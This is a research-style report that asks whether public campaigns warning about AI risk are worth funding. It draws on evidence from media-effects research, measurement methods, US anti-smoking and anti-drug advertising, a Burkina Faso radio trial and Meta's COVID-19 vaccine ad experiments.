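# Public information campaigns about AI risk: what they cost, what they change, and what earlier campaigns show

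## What an AI risk campaign is meant to do and how its effect is measured

A public information campaign is an organised attempt to change what many people know, think or do, usually through television, newspapers, film or the internet. Governments have run campaigns against smoking and drug use, and advocacy groups have run them about nuclear weapons and climate change. Campaigns about AI risk are newer. Their organisers warn of harms from artificial intelligence, and many care most about AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some buy advertising (paid media), while others try to interest journalists and online creators in covering the subject (earned media).

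It is unclear whether AI risk campaigns are a good use of money. Money spent on advertising can't also fund technical researchers or policy analysts, and a campaign can reduce the danger only if its audience influences legislators, companies or researchers.

### From money to lower risk

The case for an AI risk campaign depends on a series of steps, each leading to the next. Money buys exposure, which changes people's beliefs or their concern (how worried they say they are). Concern raises the issue's salience (how high it ranks among the problems a person thinks important). Salience leads some people to vote, protest, write to a legislator or change career. Their actions produce policy or research that makes a catastrophe less likely.

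| Link | Evidence a funder can get | Usual standing |
|---|---|---|
| Money to exposure | Invoices; reach (how many different people see a message at least once); CPM (the price of a thousand showings) | Routine measurement |
| Exposure to belief or concern | Surveys, with or without a comparison group | Frequent measurement of uneven quality |
| Concern to salience | Questions asking people to name the most important problems | Occasional measurement |
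| Salience to action | Letters, sign-ups, donations, job applications | Counts, mostly without a comparison group |
| Action to policy or research | Votes, laws, publications, officials' own accounts | Argument from historical cases |
| Policy or research to lower risk | Nothing direct | Assumption |

A campaign's effect on extinction risk will remain an assumption, because nobody can observe how often advanced AI leads to extinction with or without a campaign. Any figure for risk reduced per dollar therefore includes a guess.

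Campaigners rely most on history for the row above it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who do this kind of campaigning themselves, start from the finding that the public ranks AI low among its problems. They argue that elites and institutions settle policy on issues of low salience, so a campaign that raises salience creates "policy demand". They cite work on civil rights, climate and gun rights, and a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that scholars credit with some policy outcome since 1945. This is decent evidence that raising salience can change policy, but poor evidence of how often it does, because the count leaves out groups that tried and failed. Their own survey work concerns which messages move people, which is a much earlier step in the chain.

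### Different aims need different campaigns

Most readers will think of a campaign as an attempt to persuade people who disagree. That requires arguments, as well as messengers whom sceptics trust. The natural measure of success is the persuasion effect, which is the difference in an opinion or action between people shown a message and comparable people not shown it.

A campaign can also aim to raise the salience of AI risk. Someone who already tells pollsters that AI could escape human control, but never thinks about it when voting, does not need to be persuaded again. Repeated reminders, a link to something already on that person's mind, or a concrete thing to do might help. An opinion question will not detect this kind of success, because the person would give the same answer before and after the campaign.

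A campaign may also aim to recruit people to work on AI safety. If it reaches 5 million people and 20 of them leave their jobs to do so, that is 0.0004% of the audience, too few for any opinion survey to detect, but it might still be the most valuable thing the campaign did. An organiser who wants recruits would probably do better with a long, demanding video for engineering students than with a television spot, and would measure the result by asking applicants what led them to apply.

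### How media change what people worry about

Agenda-setting is when the amount of news coverage an issue gets influences how important people think it is. In the classic test, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote in the 1968 American presidential election. They asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes that served the town. The media's emphasis on each issue correlated with the voters' emphasis at +0.967, where +1 would be a perfect match.

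That number is based on a short list of issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare, civil rights) and on voters as a group, so it doesn't show whether people who read more about crime worried more about crime. McCombs and Shaw said that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting. They answered the objection that the press and voters were both reacting to the same events by arguing that few voters have any view of national politics except through the press. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) later judged the evidence from scores of studies mixed but supportive on the whole, especially for issues that most people do not encounter in their own lives. Human loss of control over AI is still such an issue for most people, though losing a job to AI is less so.

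Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory*, a textbook chapter, attributes the agenda-setting effect to a very large number of messages on one subject, not to any one or few of them. An advertiser with a modest budget cannot buy that many messages and has to get newsrooms interested. Researchers have mostly studied how newsrooms cover AI, rather than how the coverage affects readers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted the harms that news outlets in 27 countries attribute to AI. They found that societal risks were the most prominent and existential risks were among the least, but they did not test how readers responded to the coverage.

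Framing is how a story presents an issue, as distinct from how often the issue appears. The university web page *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces Robert Entman's definition, in which to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it or what to do. In one well-known experiment, everyone reads about a white supremacist group that wants to hold a rally in an American city. One version of the article just describes the request, while another stresses the group's right to free speech. The researchers then compare how willing the two sets of readers are to allow the rally.

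The way a message frames an issue changes how people answer questions about it. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) pooled 138 framing experiments. PoliSciData, a publisher of teaching materials, summarises the result as medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and a negligible effect on political behaviour. This suggests that a message that tests well may do little to get people to attend a town hall.

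In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why some hazards that experts rate as minor cause great alarm while known killers such as smoking and indoor radon cause little. Their model is based on signal transmission. News of a hazard passes through "stations" (scientists, agencies, reporters, activist groups, friends), and each one drops part of the message, stresses another part and adds its own interpretation. Heavy coverage, disputes among experts, drama and negative associations can all increase concern, as can what an event seems to suggest about future dangers. A train wreck that kills many people may disturb few outside their families because everyone understands trains, whereas a small accident in an unfamiliar technology suggests that nobody is in control.

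The effects of public alarm then spread beyond its original target. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter, although rival French cheesemakers had expected to profit. Alarm can also add to the physical danger. Kasperson and colleagues note that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, and those are the riskiest phases of operation.

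Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. It has since gained some experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling amplified the risk. The framework is hard to apply to AI because it defines amplification and attenuation against the experts' assessment. Campaigners in effect think the public underestimates AI existential risk, as with radon, while their critics think the public exaggerates it, as with the cheese. Experts on AI disagree with one another, so the framework can't be used to determine which side is right.

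### Four ways to measure an effect

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the message. If the groups are large enough, they differ in nothing else that matters, so a researcher can read the difference in their answers as the effect of the message plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. No other design here supports a causal claim so directly. But the noise is large compared with the effects campaigners usually hope for. By the conventional power calculation, reliably detecting a shift from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000 people in each group. Participants in an online survey also watch because they are paid to, whereas at home they skip the advertisement.

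Field experiments deal with the second problem by measuring what advertising does amid ordinary distraction. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomised the launch date and volume of a Texas governor's television advertising across media markets and tracked opinion by poll. However, the units randomised are markets rather than people, and no state has very many markets.

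A before-and-after survey without a control group is cheaper but provides much weaker evidence. Concern about AI may rise between the two surveys because of the film, because a laboratory had an accident that week, or because the first questionnaire set people thinking. The effect of the questionnaire may be small. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that asking the same question twice does little to distort an experiment, although they had only six experiments, all with convenience samples, a limitation raised in *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments*. But those experiments had randomised groups to compare. If everyone surveyed saw the film, researchers cannot separate its effect from that of the week's news.

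Repeated polls, which put the same question to a fresh sample every few months, can show whether a country is becoming more worried, but they are close to useless for judging one campaign. If a campaign changes 50,000 minds among some 260 million American adults, national opinion moves by about 0.02 percentage points, while a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Neither a flat trend nor a rising one therefore shows whether the campaign worked. Trippenbach and colleagues take flat polls and search trends as a sign that warnings of extinction do not mobilise people. That inference has some basis, because the warnings have had years of worldwide coverage, but there is no comparison group that never heard them.

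An exposure-response study compares people who saw a lot of a campaign with people who saw little, and checks whether concern about AI rises with exposure. A steady rise suggests that the campaign had an effect, but people who already worry about AI also click on more videos about it and remember more of the advertisements. Researchers can adjust for differences such as age and education, but only for those they recorded. The design is more convincing when exposure varies for reasons unrelated to opinion, for instance because the organisers bought airtime in one city and could not afford it in another.

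### Demand effects and decay

A demand effect is a change in survey answers that occurs because participants guess what the researcher hopes to find. For example, people who have just watched a film about the dangers of AI can guess the purpose of the next question. Random assignment does not remove this effect, because only the people who saw the film have that hint.

The evidence on demand effects, where participants give the answers they think the researcher wants, is fairly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published designs with over 12,000 participants and told a random share of them the experiment's purpose, in some versions stating the hypothesis. This did not change the results. Offering money for the expected answers sometimes did, but not on average. A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying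 attention* (2019), relays an explanation from a researcher named Sood, that participants don't try to please the experimenter because they are barely reading. If so, the same inattention presumably weakens the message too, and survey experiments would understate its effect on people who pay attention. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the later evidence and also judge the potential impact to be limited in well-designed experiments.

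Decay, the shrinking of a persuasion effect in the days or weeks after exposure, looks like the bigger problem. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, told Americans where the parties stood on five policy issues and found that about half of the influence remained three days later. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an older framing experiment that moved support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the effect was 0.41 points, but only about half of the participants returned for the second survey, a common problem with follow-ups, so that figure is not statistically distinguishable from either zero or 0.71.

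None of these studies tested warnings about AI. Campaigns also repeat their messages, which experiments usually do not, and repetition might offset the decay in effects. Baum and colleagues concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of respondents to detect cumulative effects from partisan media, so for now no one knows whether repetition offsets the decay.

### The cost of one changed mind

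A simple formula puts these quantities together:

*cost per person persuaded = budget ÷ (people reached × persuasion effect × share of the effect that lasts)*

A hypothetical campaign spends $1 million, reaches 5 million people and has an effect of 1 percentage point. That effect amounts to 50,000 people, at a cost of $20 each. If half the effect fades, 25,000 remain, at $40 each.

The answer is only as accurate as the middle term. If the experiment behind that 1 point has a margin of error of 0.8 points either way, which would be precise for this field, the true cost before accounting for decay could be anything from about $11 to $100. If the range of possible effects includes zero, the cost has no upper limit. The 1 point is also a net figure, so it could mean that 3 people in 100 became more worried and 2 became less worried. The formula also needs an outcome that people either have or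 lack, such as supporting a law, because a rise of 0.1 on a scale of concern does not give a number of people.

How much decay matters depends on when the campaign needs people to act. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised evaluation, put the cost of the Texas advertisements at about $3 million a week to move 5% of 14 million voters, or less than $5 a vote. Almost none of the effect remained a week later. That is still a bargain for a candidate just before an election. A campaign about AI seldom has an election date to aim at, so unless a legislative vote is near, the formula should use the share of the effect that lasts for months.

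The formula also covers only the cost of changing beliefs, and the cost per result multiplies with each later step. If one in a thousand of the 50,000 people in the invented example writes to a legislator, the campaign has produced 50 letters at $20,000 each.

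## Anti-smoking and anti-drug advertising in the United States

Health agencies have been measuring the links between advertising and behaviour for much longer than AI campaigners have. Two US government campaigns are useful to compare because both had large budgets, national reach and years of survey data. The campaign against adult smoking is regarded as highly cost-effective, while the one against teenage drug use had no detectable benefit and may have made some teenagers more inclined to use marijuana.

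### Tips From Former Smokers

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, launched *Tips From Former Smokers* in March 2012 with 12 weeks of advertising. The advertisements showed real people whom smoking had made ill or disabled, through conditions including amputated limbs, throat cancer, paralysis, strokes and heart attacks (Bernstein, 2014, *Government anti-smoking campaign cost just $480 per quitter, study finds*). About two-thirds of the advertisements carried the number of a national telephone quitline, which smokers could call for help, according to *Cessation Outcomes Among Quitline Callers in Three States*.

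Maciosek, Armour and colleagues, in *Budgetary impact from multiple perspectives of sustained antitobacco national media campaigns*, put the cost at $47.9 million. Of this, $38.1 million went to media space, $6.7 million to making the advertisements and $3.1 million to evaluation.

Calls to quitlines measure part of the response without relying on people's memory. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, reports 207,519 more calls to the quitline than in the same period of 2011, a rise of 132%. In *The Dose–Response Relationship Between Tobacco Education Advertising and Calls to Quitlines*, Davis, Alexander and colleagues (2015) found that an extra 100 gross rating points of advertising a week was associated with 89 more calls a week in a typical area code, when the advertisement showed the quitline number. An extra 100 points means an average of one more showing per household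 in the market.

Many callers never quit, so CDC also surveyed 3,051 smokers before and after the 12-week campaign. *Effect of the first federally funded US antismoking national media campaign* (McAfee, Davis and colleagues, 2013) reports that, at the second survey, 78% remembered seeing at least one of the television advertisements. The share reporting an attempt to quit rose from 31.1% to 34.8%, equivalent to 1.64 million additional smokers nationwide. Of the smokers who had tried to quit, 13.4% were still not smoking at the follow-up, which would be about 220,000 of the 1.64 million. CDC expected many of them to relapse. NAQC's *CDC Reports on the Effect of the First Federally Funded US Anti-smoking* (2013) gives CDC's estimate that more than 100,000 would likely quit permanently.

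This before-and-after survey had no control group, so it is weak evidence that the advertisements caused the rise. The estimate of 220,000 also relies on the assumption that smokers prompted by an advertisement succeed as often as those who try on their own. Quitline records suggest they succeed less often. *Cessation Outcomes Among Quitline Callers in Three States* cites figures from 23 state quitlines, where calls rose by 89% during the campaign but the number of callers who quit for seven days rose by only 22%. The advertisements apparently brought in many people who were less ready to stop.

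The best evidence that the campaign worked came a year later, when CDC randomised part of it. *Increasing the Dose of Television Advertising in a National Antismoking Media Campaign* (McAfee, Davis and colleagues, 2016) describes how the agency bought three months of national advertising and then tripled the dose in 67 of 190 media markets, chosen at random. In the high-dose markets, 38.8% of smokers reported an attempt to quit, against 34.9% in the others. Every market received some advertising, so the trial measured only the effect of additional advertising. Quit attempts were still self-reported, and smokers who had seen the advertisements more often may have felt more pressure to say they had tried.

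### Seven years of estimates

Later studies extended the estimates to 2018. Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, followed 9,653 smokers in an online panel and compared their attempts to quit with the volume of advertising in their area at the time. An average of 1,200 gross rating points per quarter, or about 12 showings per household, was associated with an increase of 3.9 percentage points in the share who had tried to quit in the past three months. Shrestha, Davis and colleagues, in *Cost Effectiveness of the Tips From Former Smokers® Campaign*, used the same quit attempts to estimate lifetime quits and years of life gained.

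| Estimate for 2012–2018 | What smokers reported | What the researchers modelled or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 16.4 million added quit attempts (Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues) | Whether they had stopped for a day or longer in the past three months | The rate without advertising; one average effect for all seven years |
| 1.0 million quits lasting at least a year (Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues) | Abstinence at six months (7.2% of those who tried), measured for four of the seven years | Relapse of 15.3% after that, from other studies |
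| 642,200 lifetime quits (Shrestha and colleagues) | The same six-month reports | Lifetime relapse of 45.9%, from other studies |
| 803,800 life-years gained (Shrestha and colleagues) | Nothing further | Survival rates of smokers and former smokers |

Only about one in 25 of the additional quit attempts led to a lifetime quit. The 16.4 million figure counts attempts rather than people, so a smoker who tried in 2013 and again in 2016 can appear twice.

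*Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign* (Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues, 2019) found a smaller effect using independent data from a government telephone survey of 357,180 smokers. Where there had been no advertising, 54.8% reported trying to quit in the past year. This rose to 56.7% where there had been between 1,081 and 2,160 points of advertising over the year, the range closest to the campaign's usual volume. The gap of 1.9 percentage points is about half the 3.9 found in the online panel. The two surveys asked about different periods, and smokers may forget attempts from many months ago. The campaign may also have led some smokers who would have tried to quit that year anyway to try sooner or more often.

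### The cost of a quitter and of a year of life

*A Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of the First Federally Funded Antismoking Campaign* (Xu, Alexander and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the 2012 campaign cost $480 per quitter, $2,819 per premature death averted and $393 per year of life saved. The first figure applies the previous section's cost formula to a better outcome, dividing $48 million by roughly 100,000 lasting quitters.

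These figures count only what CDC spent. Shrestha and colleagues put the campaign's cost at $490 million over the seven years to 2018, or about $610 per life-year gained. Smokers and their insurers spent another $3.2 billion on medication and counselling for the quit attempts it prompted. Including that spending raises the cost to about $4,600 per life-year. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that the campaign still saved money overall because former smokers need less medical care, but their estimate leaves out the cost of caring for people during the extra years they live.

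CDC compares such results with a benchmark of $50,000 per life-year, and its press release calls the campaign a "best buy". Given the $393 figure, the campaign would be cost-effective by that standard even if its true effect were a hundredth of the estimate. A sceptic therefore has to argue that the effect was close to zero, which the randomised trial makes hard. Sceptics can fairly object, though, that CDC ran the campaign while its own staff and those of RTI International, a research institute, wrote most of the evaluations.

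The effect on the national smoking rate is still small. In a simulation by Maciosek and colleagues, one year of such advertising lowers the adult rate by 0.1 percentage points ten years after it starts, and ten years of advertising lowers it by 1.2 points.

### The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign

Between 1998 and 2004 the US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, according to *The Best Laid Plans*, an issue brief on the results. The campaign aimed to teach people aged 9 to 18 to reject illegal drugs, prevent them from starting and persuade occasional users to stop. It cost about twice what the CDC spent on *Tips* in seven years, so a small budget can't explain its results.

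Congress required an evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign. Between September 1999 and June 2004, interviewers visited three nationally representative groups of young people at home, four times each, and asked about marijuana use, intentions and beliefs (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008, *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*). The first round had 8,117 participants and the fourth had 5,126. The researchers compared young people who had seen more of the advertising with those who had seen less.

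Most analyses of the federal antidrug media campaign showed no effect. In one round of the evaluation, young people who had seen more of the advertisements later had weaker intentions to avoid marijuana. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evaluation and also reported that greater exposure was associated with higher rates of starting marijuana in one round, and over the whole period among girls and the youngest teenagers, according to a passage reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*. Users who saw more of the advertising were no more likely to quit.

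One explanation, suggested by the evaluators and quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, is that exposure may have changed young people's perceptions of how many of their peers use marijuana. Frequent warnings imply that drug use is common, and a 13-year-old who believes this may feel less odd about trying it. Another explanation is reactance, in which people who feel they are being told what to do become keener to do the opposite.

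The harm is less certain than the lack of benefit. The evaluators ran many comparisons, and a few will suggest harm by chance. They also did not randomise exposure. They compared exposure in one round with behaviour in the next, but teenagers who were already curious about drugs may still have watched more of the advertisements. One later study, described in *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, is more favourable. It followed 2,993 adolescents and found that existing cannabis users who rated the advertisements highly used less cannabis a year later, but it found no such reduction among non-users. Users who like an anti-drug advertisement may already have been thinking of cutting down, so this is weak evidence that the advertisements worked.

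The conclusion depended heavily on the evaluation design. Between 2002 and 2004, the share of non-users who said they would "definitely not" try marijuana rose significantly, according to the 2004 evaluation report, quoted by Drug Policy Facts. In a before-and-after survey like the first one for *Tips*, that rise would have looked like an effect of the campaign, but comparing people by their exposure to the advertising gave no sign that the advertising had caused it. Parents' reports of their own behavior were also misleading. Some results suggested that parents who saw the advertising monitored and talked to their children more, but the children's accounts did not match.

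The evaluators were also more independent than those who assessed *Tips*. The White House drug policy office ran the campaign, but Orwin, Cadell and colleagues wrote *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* under a contract with a research agency, the National Institute on Drug Abuse.

### The average health campaign

The effect of *Tips* on behaviour is near the low end of the normal range. *A Community-wide Media Campaign to Promote Walking in a Missouri Town* found differences of 3 to 10 percentage points between people who had seen the campaign and people who had not, and describes this as consistent with other research on health campaigns. Such comparisons probably overstate the campaigns' effects, since nobody randomised who saw them.

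The reviews share this weakness. *Do mass media campaigns improve physical activity?* pooled nine studies, none of them randomised and two without a comparison group. *Effect of a mass radio campaign on family behaviours and child survival* (Sarrassat, Meda and colleagues, 2018) summarises four earlier reviews, which found small to moderate effects on behaviour. Most of that evidence came from non-randomised studies, and the few randomised ones often found no effect. The paper also cites a review of child health campaigns in poorer countries. In that review, 26 of the 32 better-designed evaluations reported some benefit, but the reviewers suspected that failed campaigns tend to go unpublished.

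The gap between randomised and other studies could mean that the weaker designs exaggerate the effects, or that the randomised trials delivered too little advertising to change anyone. Robert Hornik, who later led the paper on the anti-drug campaign, suggested the second explanation in 2002. Testing it requires a randomised trial with very heavy exposure to the advertising.

### Radio and child deaths in Burkina Faso

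Sarrassat and colleagues ran such a trial in rural Burkina Faso, where about one child in nine died before age five. They chose 14 areas, each with its own community radio station, and randomly assigned seven to a campaign that lasted almost three years. Development Media International ran the campaign, broadcasting one-minute spots about ten times a day and two-hour programmes five days a week. The broadcasts covered 17 behaviours, such as taking a feverish child to a clinic, giving birth in a health facility and washing hands with soap. By the end, 82% of the women surveyed in the campaign areas recognised the spots.

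In the campaign's first year, consultations for children under five were an estimated 35% higher than the researchers would have expected without it, and births in health facilities rose by 7%. These numbers come from clinic records, so they do not depend on what mothers told interviewers.

The campaign had no detectable effect on child deaths. Mortality after the first month of life fell from 125.1 to 85.1 per 1,000 live births in the campaign areas, and from 93.3 to 58.5 in the other areas. After adjustment for the different starting points, the risk of death was the same in both groups.

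The trial may have been too small to detect a reduction in deaths. It had 14 areas, and deaths were falling rapidly everywhere, so the results are compatible with anything from an 18% reduction to a 22% increase. Development Media International had predicted a reduction of 16% to 23%. Alternatively, the extra visits may not have saved many lives. *Behavior Change After 20 Months of a Radio Campaign* (Sarrassat, Meda and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same trial, found improvement in some occasional actions, such as seeking care for a child with diarrhoea, but little or none in daily habits that prevent illness, such as handwashing and using bed nets.

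In *Modelling the effect of a mass radio campaign on child mortality*, Murray, Head and colleagues (2018), some of whom work for Development Media International, used clinic attendance to model the campaign's effect on deaths. This kind of model requires an assumption about how many lives a clinic visit saves, which the trial could not confirm. The *Tips* figures for deaths and life-years are also modelled, but the evidence behind them is stronger because researchers have directly compared the survival of smokers and former smokers.

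### Conditions for success

*Tips* and the anti-drug campaign differed in audience, decade, drug and evaluator, so comparing them can't prove which difference mattered. Four conditions look important, and some evidence from outside the two campaigns supports each.

CDC asked smokers to quit, a clear personal action that most of them already wanted to take. Maciosek and colleagues note that 68% of American smokers want to quit for good and that more than half report trying in the past year. By contrast, most of the anti-drug campaign's audience did not use marijuana, and the campaign aimed to keep them from starting. Its advertisements gave these people nothing new to do, but did give them a reason to think about marijuana.

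Smokers also had a service to call. According to *A Review of Economic Evaluations of Tobacco Control Programs*, a Scottish campaign that combined advertising with a telephone line and a booklet cost $341 to $748 per quitter. This is close to the American figure.

People have to keep seeing anti-smoking advertising for it to keep working. *Antismoking Media Campaign and Smoking Cessation Outcomes, New York State, 2003-2009* reports that gains in quitting levelled off in 2008 and 2009 as the state cut its advertising. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* found that youth smoking in Florida fell by 31.3% during the state's "truth" campaign for teenagers, then fell more slowly, by 14.6% over three years, after the campaign ended in 2001. Neither state was compared with a control group, and other things changed in those years. Continued exposure also doesn't help if the message is wrong, as the anti-drug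 campaign showed over years of advertising.

The last condition is a measurable outcome, which lets organisers see when a campaign is failing and change it. The CDC could ask smokers a simple question every few months, and it knew how many years of life quitting adds on average.

### Personal and political calls to action

Quitting smoking lowers a smoker's own risk of dying, but AI risk campaigns have no equivalent action to recommend, since someone who stops using a chatbot faces the same existential risk from AI as before. Organisers also can't measure whether a campaign reduces that risk. They could run advertisements for a long time, but this would be expensive, as *Tips* cost about $70 million a year. The evaluators' theory about the anti-drug advertisements suggests that repeated warnings about companies racing to build powerful AI might make the race look normal or unstoppable. This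 is speculation, but organisers could test for the effect before buying airtime.

Campaigners can reply that political campaigns also give viewers something to do, such as contacting a representative. In some respects this is easier than quitting smoking, because it takes a few minutes, happens once and carries no risk of relapse. It is more like a clinic visit or a vaccination than a daily habit, and in Burkina Faso the occasional actions improved. It also matters less that an advertisement's effect fades, because a viewer who writes the same evening has already acted. A website that finds the right representative and supplies a draft can help viewers act, as the quitline helps smokers. Organisers can also count the messages and, as CDC did in 2013, randomise which media markets get more advertising.

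The weakness in the comparison is that a lasting quit is worth something whether or not anyone else quits, while a single letter is worth almost nothing alone. Even 5,000 letters may decide a close vote or change nothing. The letter writer also has less to gain than the smoker, because the benefit depends on thousands of strangers writing too and on legislators responding. But a law that passes protects people who never saw the advertisement, so a successful political campaign could achieve far more per dollar than *Tips* did. The 2012 *Tips* campaign spent about $29 for each additional smoker who tried to quit. If an AI campaign spent the same amount per letter, its funder would still have to guess how much each letter was worth.

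Research on media and policymakers provides little evidence for or against that guess. *Using media to impact health policy-making*, a systematic review, found only ten evaluations that met its criteria. One was of a television talk show in Pakistan that tried to get district health policymakers to make on-camera commitments about maternal and newborn health. Its only evidence was interviews with 20 of the 31 participants.

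## Randomised tests of advertising and news stories

Health agencies rarely randomise who sees their advertisements, partly because television reaches whole cities at once. Social media platforms choose advertisements for each user separately, so it is easy to run experiments on campaigns there. Public health organisations ran hundreds of these experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) pooled 819 randomised experiments on vaccine advertising. The advertisements, which 174 organisations ran on Facebook and Instagram between December 2020 and November 2021, cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. The pool includes nearly every experiment of this kind on the two platforms in that period, so the average should not be distorted by leaving out unpublished failures, as may happen in reviews of older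 health campaigns.

### How the vaccine experiments worked

Each time Facebook or Instagram has space for an advertisement, an automatic auction decides which advertiser gets it. For each vaccine campaign, Meta, which owns both platforms, randomly assigned users to a treatment group or a control group. When the campaign won an auction, Meta showed the advertisement to users in the treatment group and withheld it from users in the control group. Both groups therefore consist of people the campaign would have reached if Meta had not withheld any advertisements.

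Meta then polled some people in each group about vaccines. The polling took place 4 to 48 hours after the auction, according to an earlier version of the paper, Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2022), *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs*. The experiments therefore don't show whether the effects lasted longer than two days.

The two groups were not perfectly comparable. Meta polled people in the treatment group only if they had seen the advertisement, but polled people in the control group even if they had never scrolled down to where it would have appeared. Fast scrollers were therefore probably more common in the control group. Athey and colleagues adjusted for each user's age and sex, and for Meta's predictions of their behaviour on the platform. Leaving out those predictions lowers the estimated average effect from 0.55 to 0.44 percentage points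 but does not eliminate it.

The advertisements raised the share of favourable answers by an estimated 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. A single experiment could not have detected this, because the average one had 1,861 respondents, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 6 points. Only 99 of the 819 experiments produced statistically significant results at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about 82. An organisation that increased a campaign's budget after one good test could easily have been reacting to noise, and so could a funder who is shown a single successful test of an AI advertisement.

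### The cost per person influenced

Athey and colleagues calculate the cost in two steps:

- 2.1 billion people reached × 0.0055 = 11.55 million people influenced
- $39.4 million ÷ 11.55 million people = $3.41 per person

This is the formula for the cost of a changed mind, with the decay term left out. "Influenced" means a person's answer moved from unfavourable to favourable, and the 11.55 million is a net figure. The calculation overstates the cost by counting each person once even if several campaigns reached them, but understates it by leaving out the cost of making the advertisements. The sampling error in the 0.55 points gives a range of about $2.65 to $4.80.

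The cost per person influenced was low largely because the advertising space was cheap. The campaigns reached audiences in nearly every country and paid less than 2 cents for each person reached. If a campaign had the same effect but paid 20 cents per person reached, as in the earlier invented example, it would pay about $36 for each person influenced. Advertising to American voters usually costs more than advertising to a worldwide audience, so $3.41 per person influenced is probably too low for a campaign about AI legislation in the United States.

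The cost also depends on what the campaign is trying to change.

| Subject of the poll question | Rise in favourable answers (points) | Cost per person influenced | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing where to get a vaccine | 1.23 | $0.77 | Yes |
| Whether people they respect approve of vaccination | 0.81 | $1.00 | Yes |
| Vaccine safety | 0.62 | $3.20 | Yes |
| Vaccine effectiveness | 0.45 | $2.43 | No |
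| Importance of vaccination | 0.43 | $2.41 | Yes |
| Trust in the advertiser | 0.12 | $11.69 | No |
| Willingness to get vaccinated | 0.10 | $17.14 | No |

The advertisements were best at giving people practical information. Their estimated effect on willingness to get vaccinated, the outcome closest to the organisations' goal, was about a twelfth as large. The true effect could also be zero, in which case spending more on the advertisements would not have made more people willing.

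Commercial advertising seems to have larger effects. Athey and colleagues cite a study of 2,892 experiments in which online advertisements raised people's stated intention to buy a product by about 10% relative to its starting level. The vaccine advertisements raised favourable answers by about 1% on the same measure. Changing someone's mind about a vaccine is presumably harder than interesting them in a product, and persuading people about AI existential risk seems closer to the vaccine case.

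Meta has a financial interest in the finding that advertising on its platforms works. One of the four researchers was a Meta employee who owned its stock, another was a contractor whose work Meta paid for, and a third had consulted for Meta and received research funding from it. The randomisation and the use of nearly all available experiments limit how much these ties could have biased the result.

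### From beliefs to vaccinations

Athey and colleagues also estimate a cost of $5.68 per additional vaccination. They compared 2,710 American counties and found that each additional favourable survey answer was associated with about 0.6 additional vaccinations. Dividing $3.41, the cost per additional favourable answer, by 0.6 gives $5.68.

This estimate is much less reliable than the $3.41 figure. Counties where people think well of vaccines differ from other counties in many ways, including access to clinics. Someone who changed their answer yesterday because of an advertisement may also be less committed than someone who has held the same view for years. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate would not hold if the effect were very short-lived, and they had no data on whether the people in the experiments got vaccinated.

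Experiments that measured behaviour directly have mixed results. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* reports that posts by the UN children's agency UNICEF in Ukraine, India and Pakistan had no detectable effect on vaccination rates in three large studies, two of them randomised. The posts ran in early 2022, when many people eager for a vaccine had probably already had one. By contrast, Athey and colleagues cite a YouTube experiment, randomised by location, that produced additional vaccinations for about $1 each.

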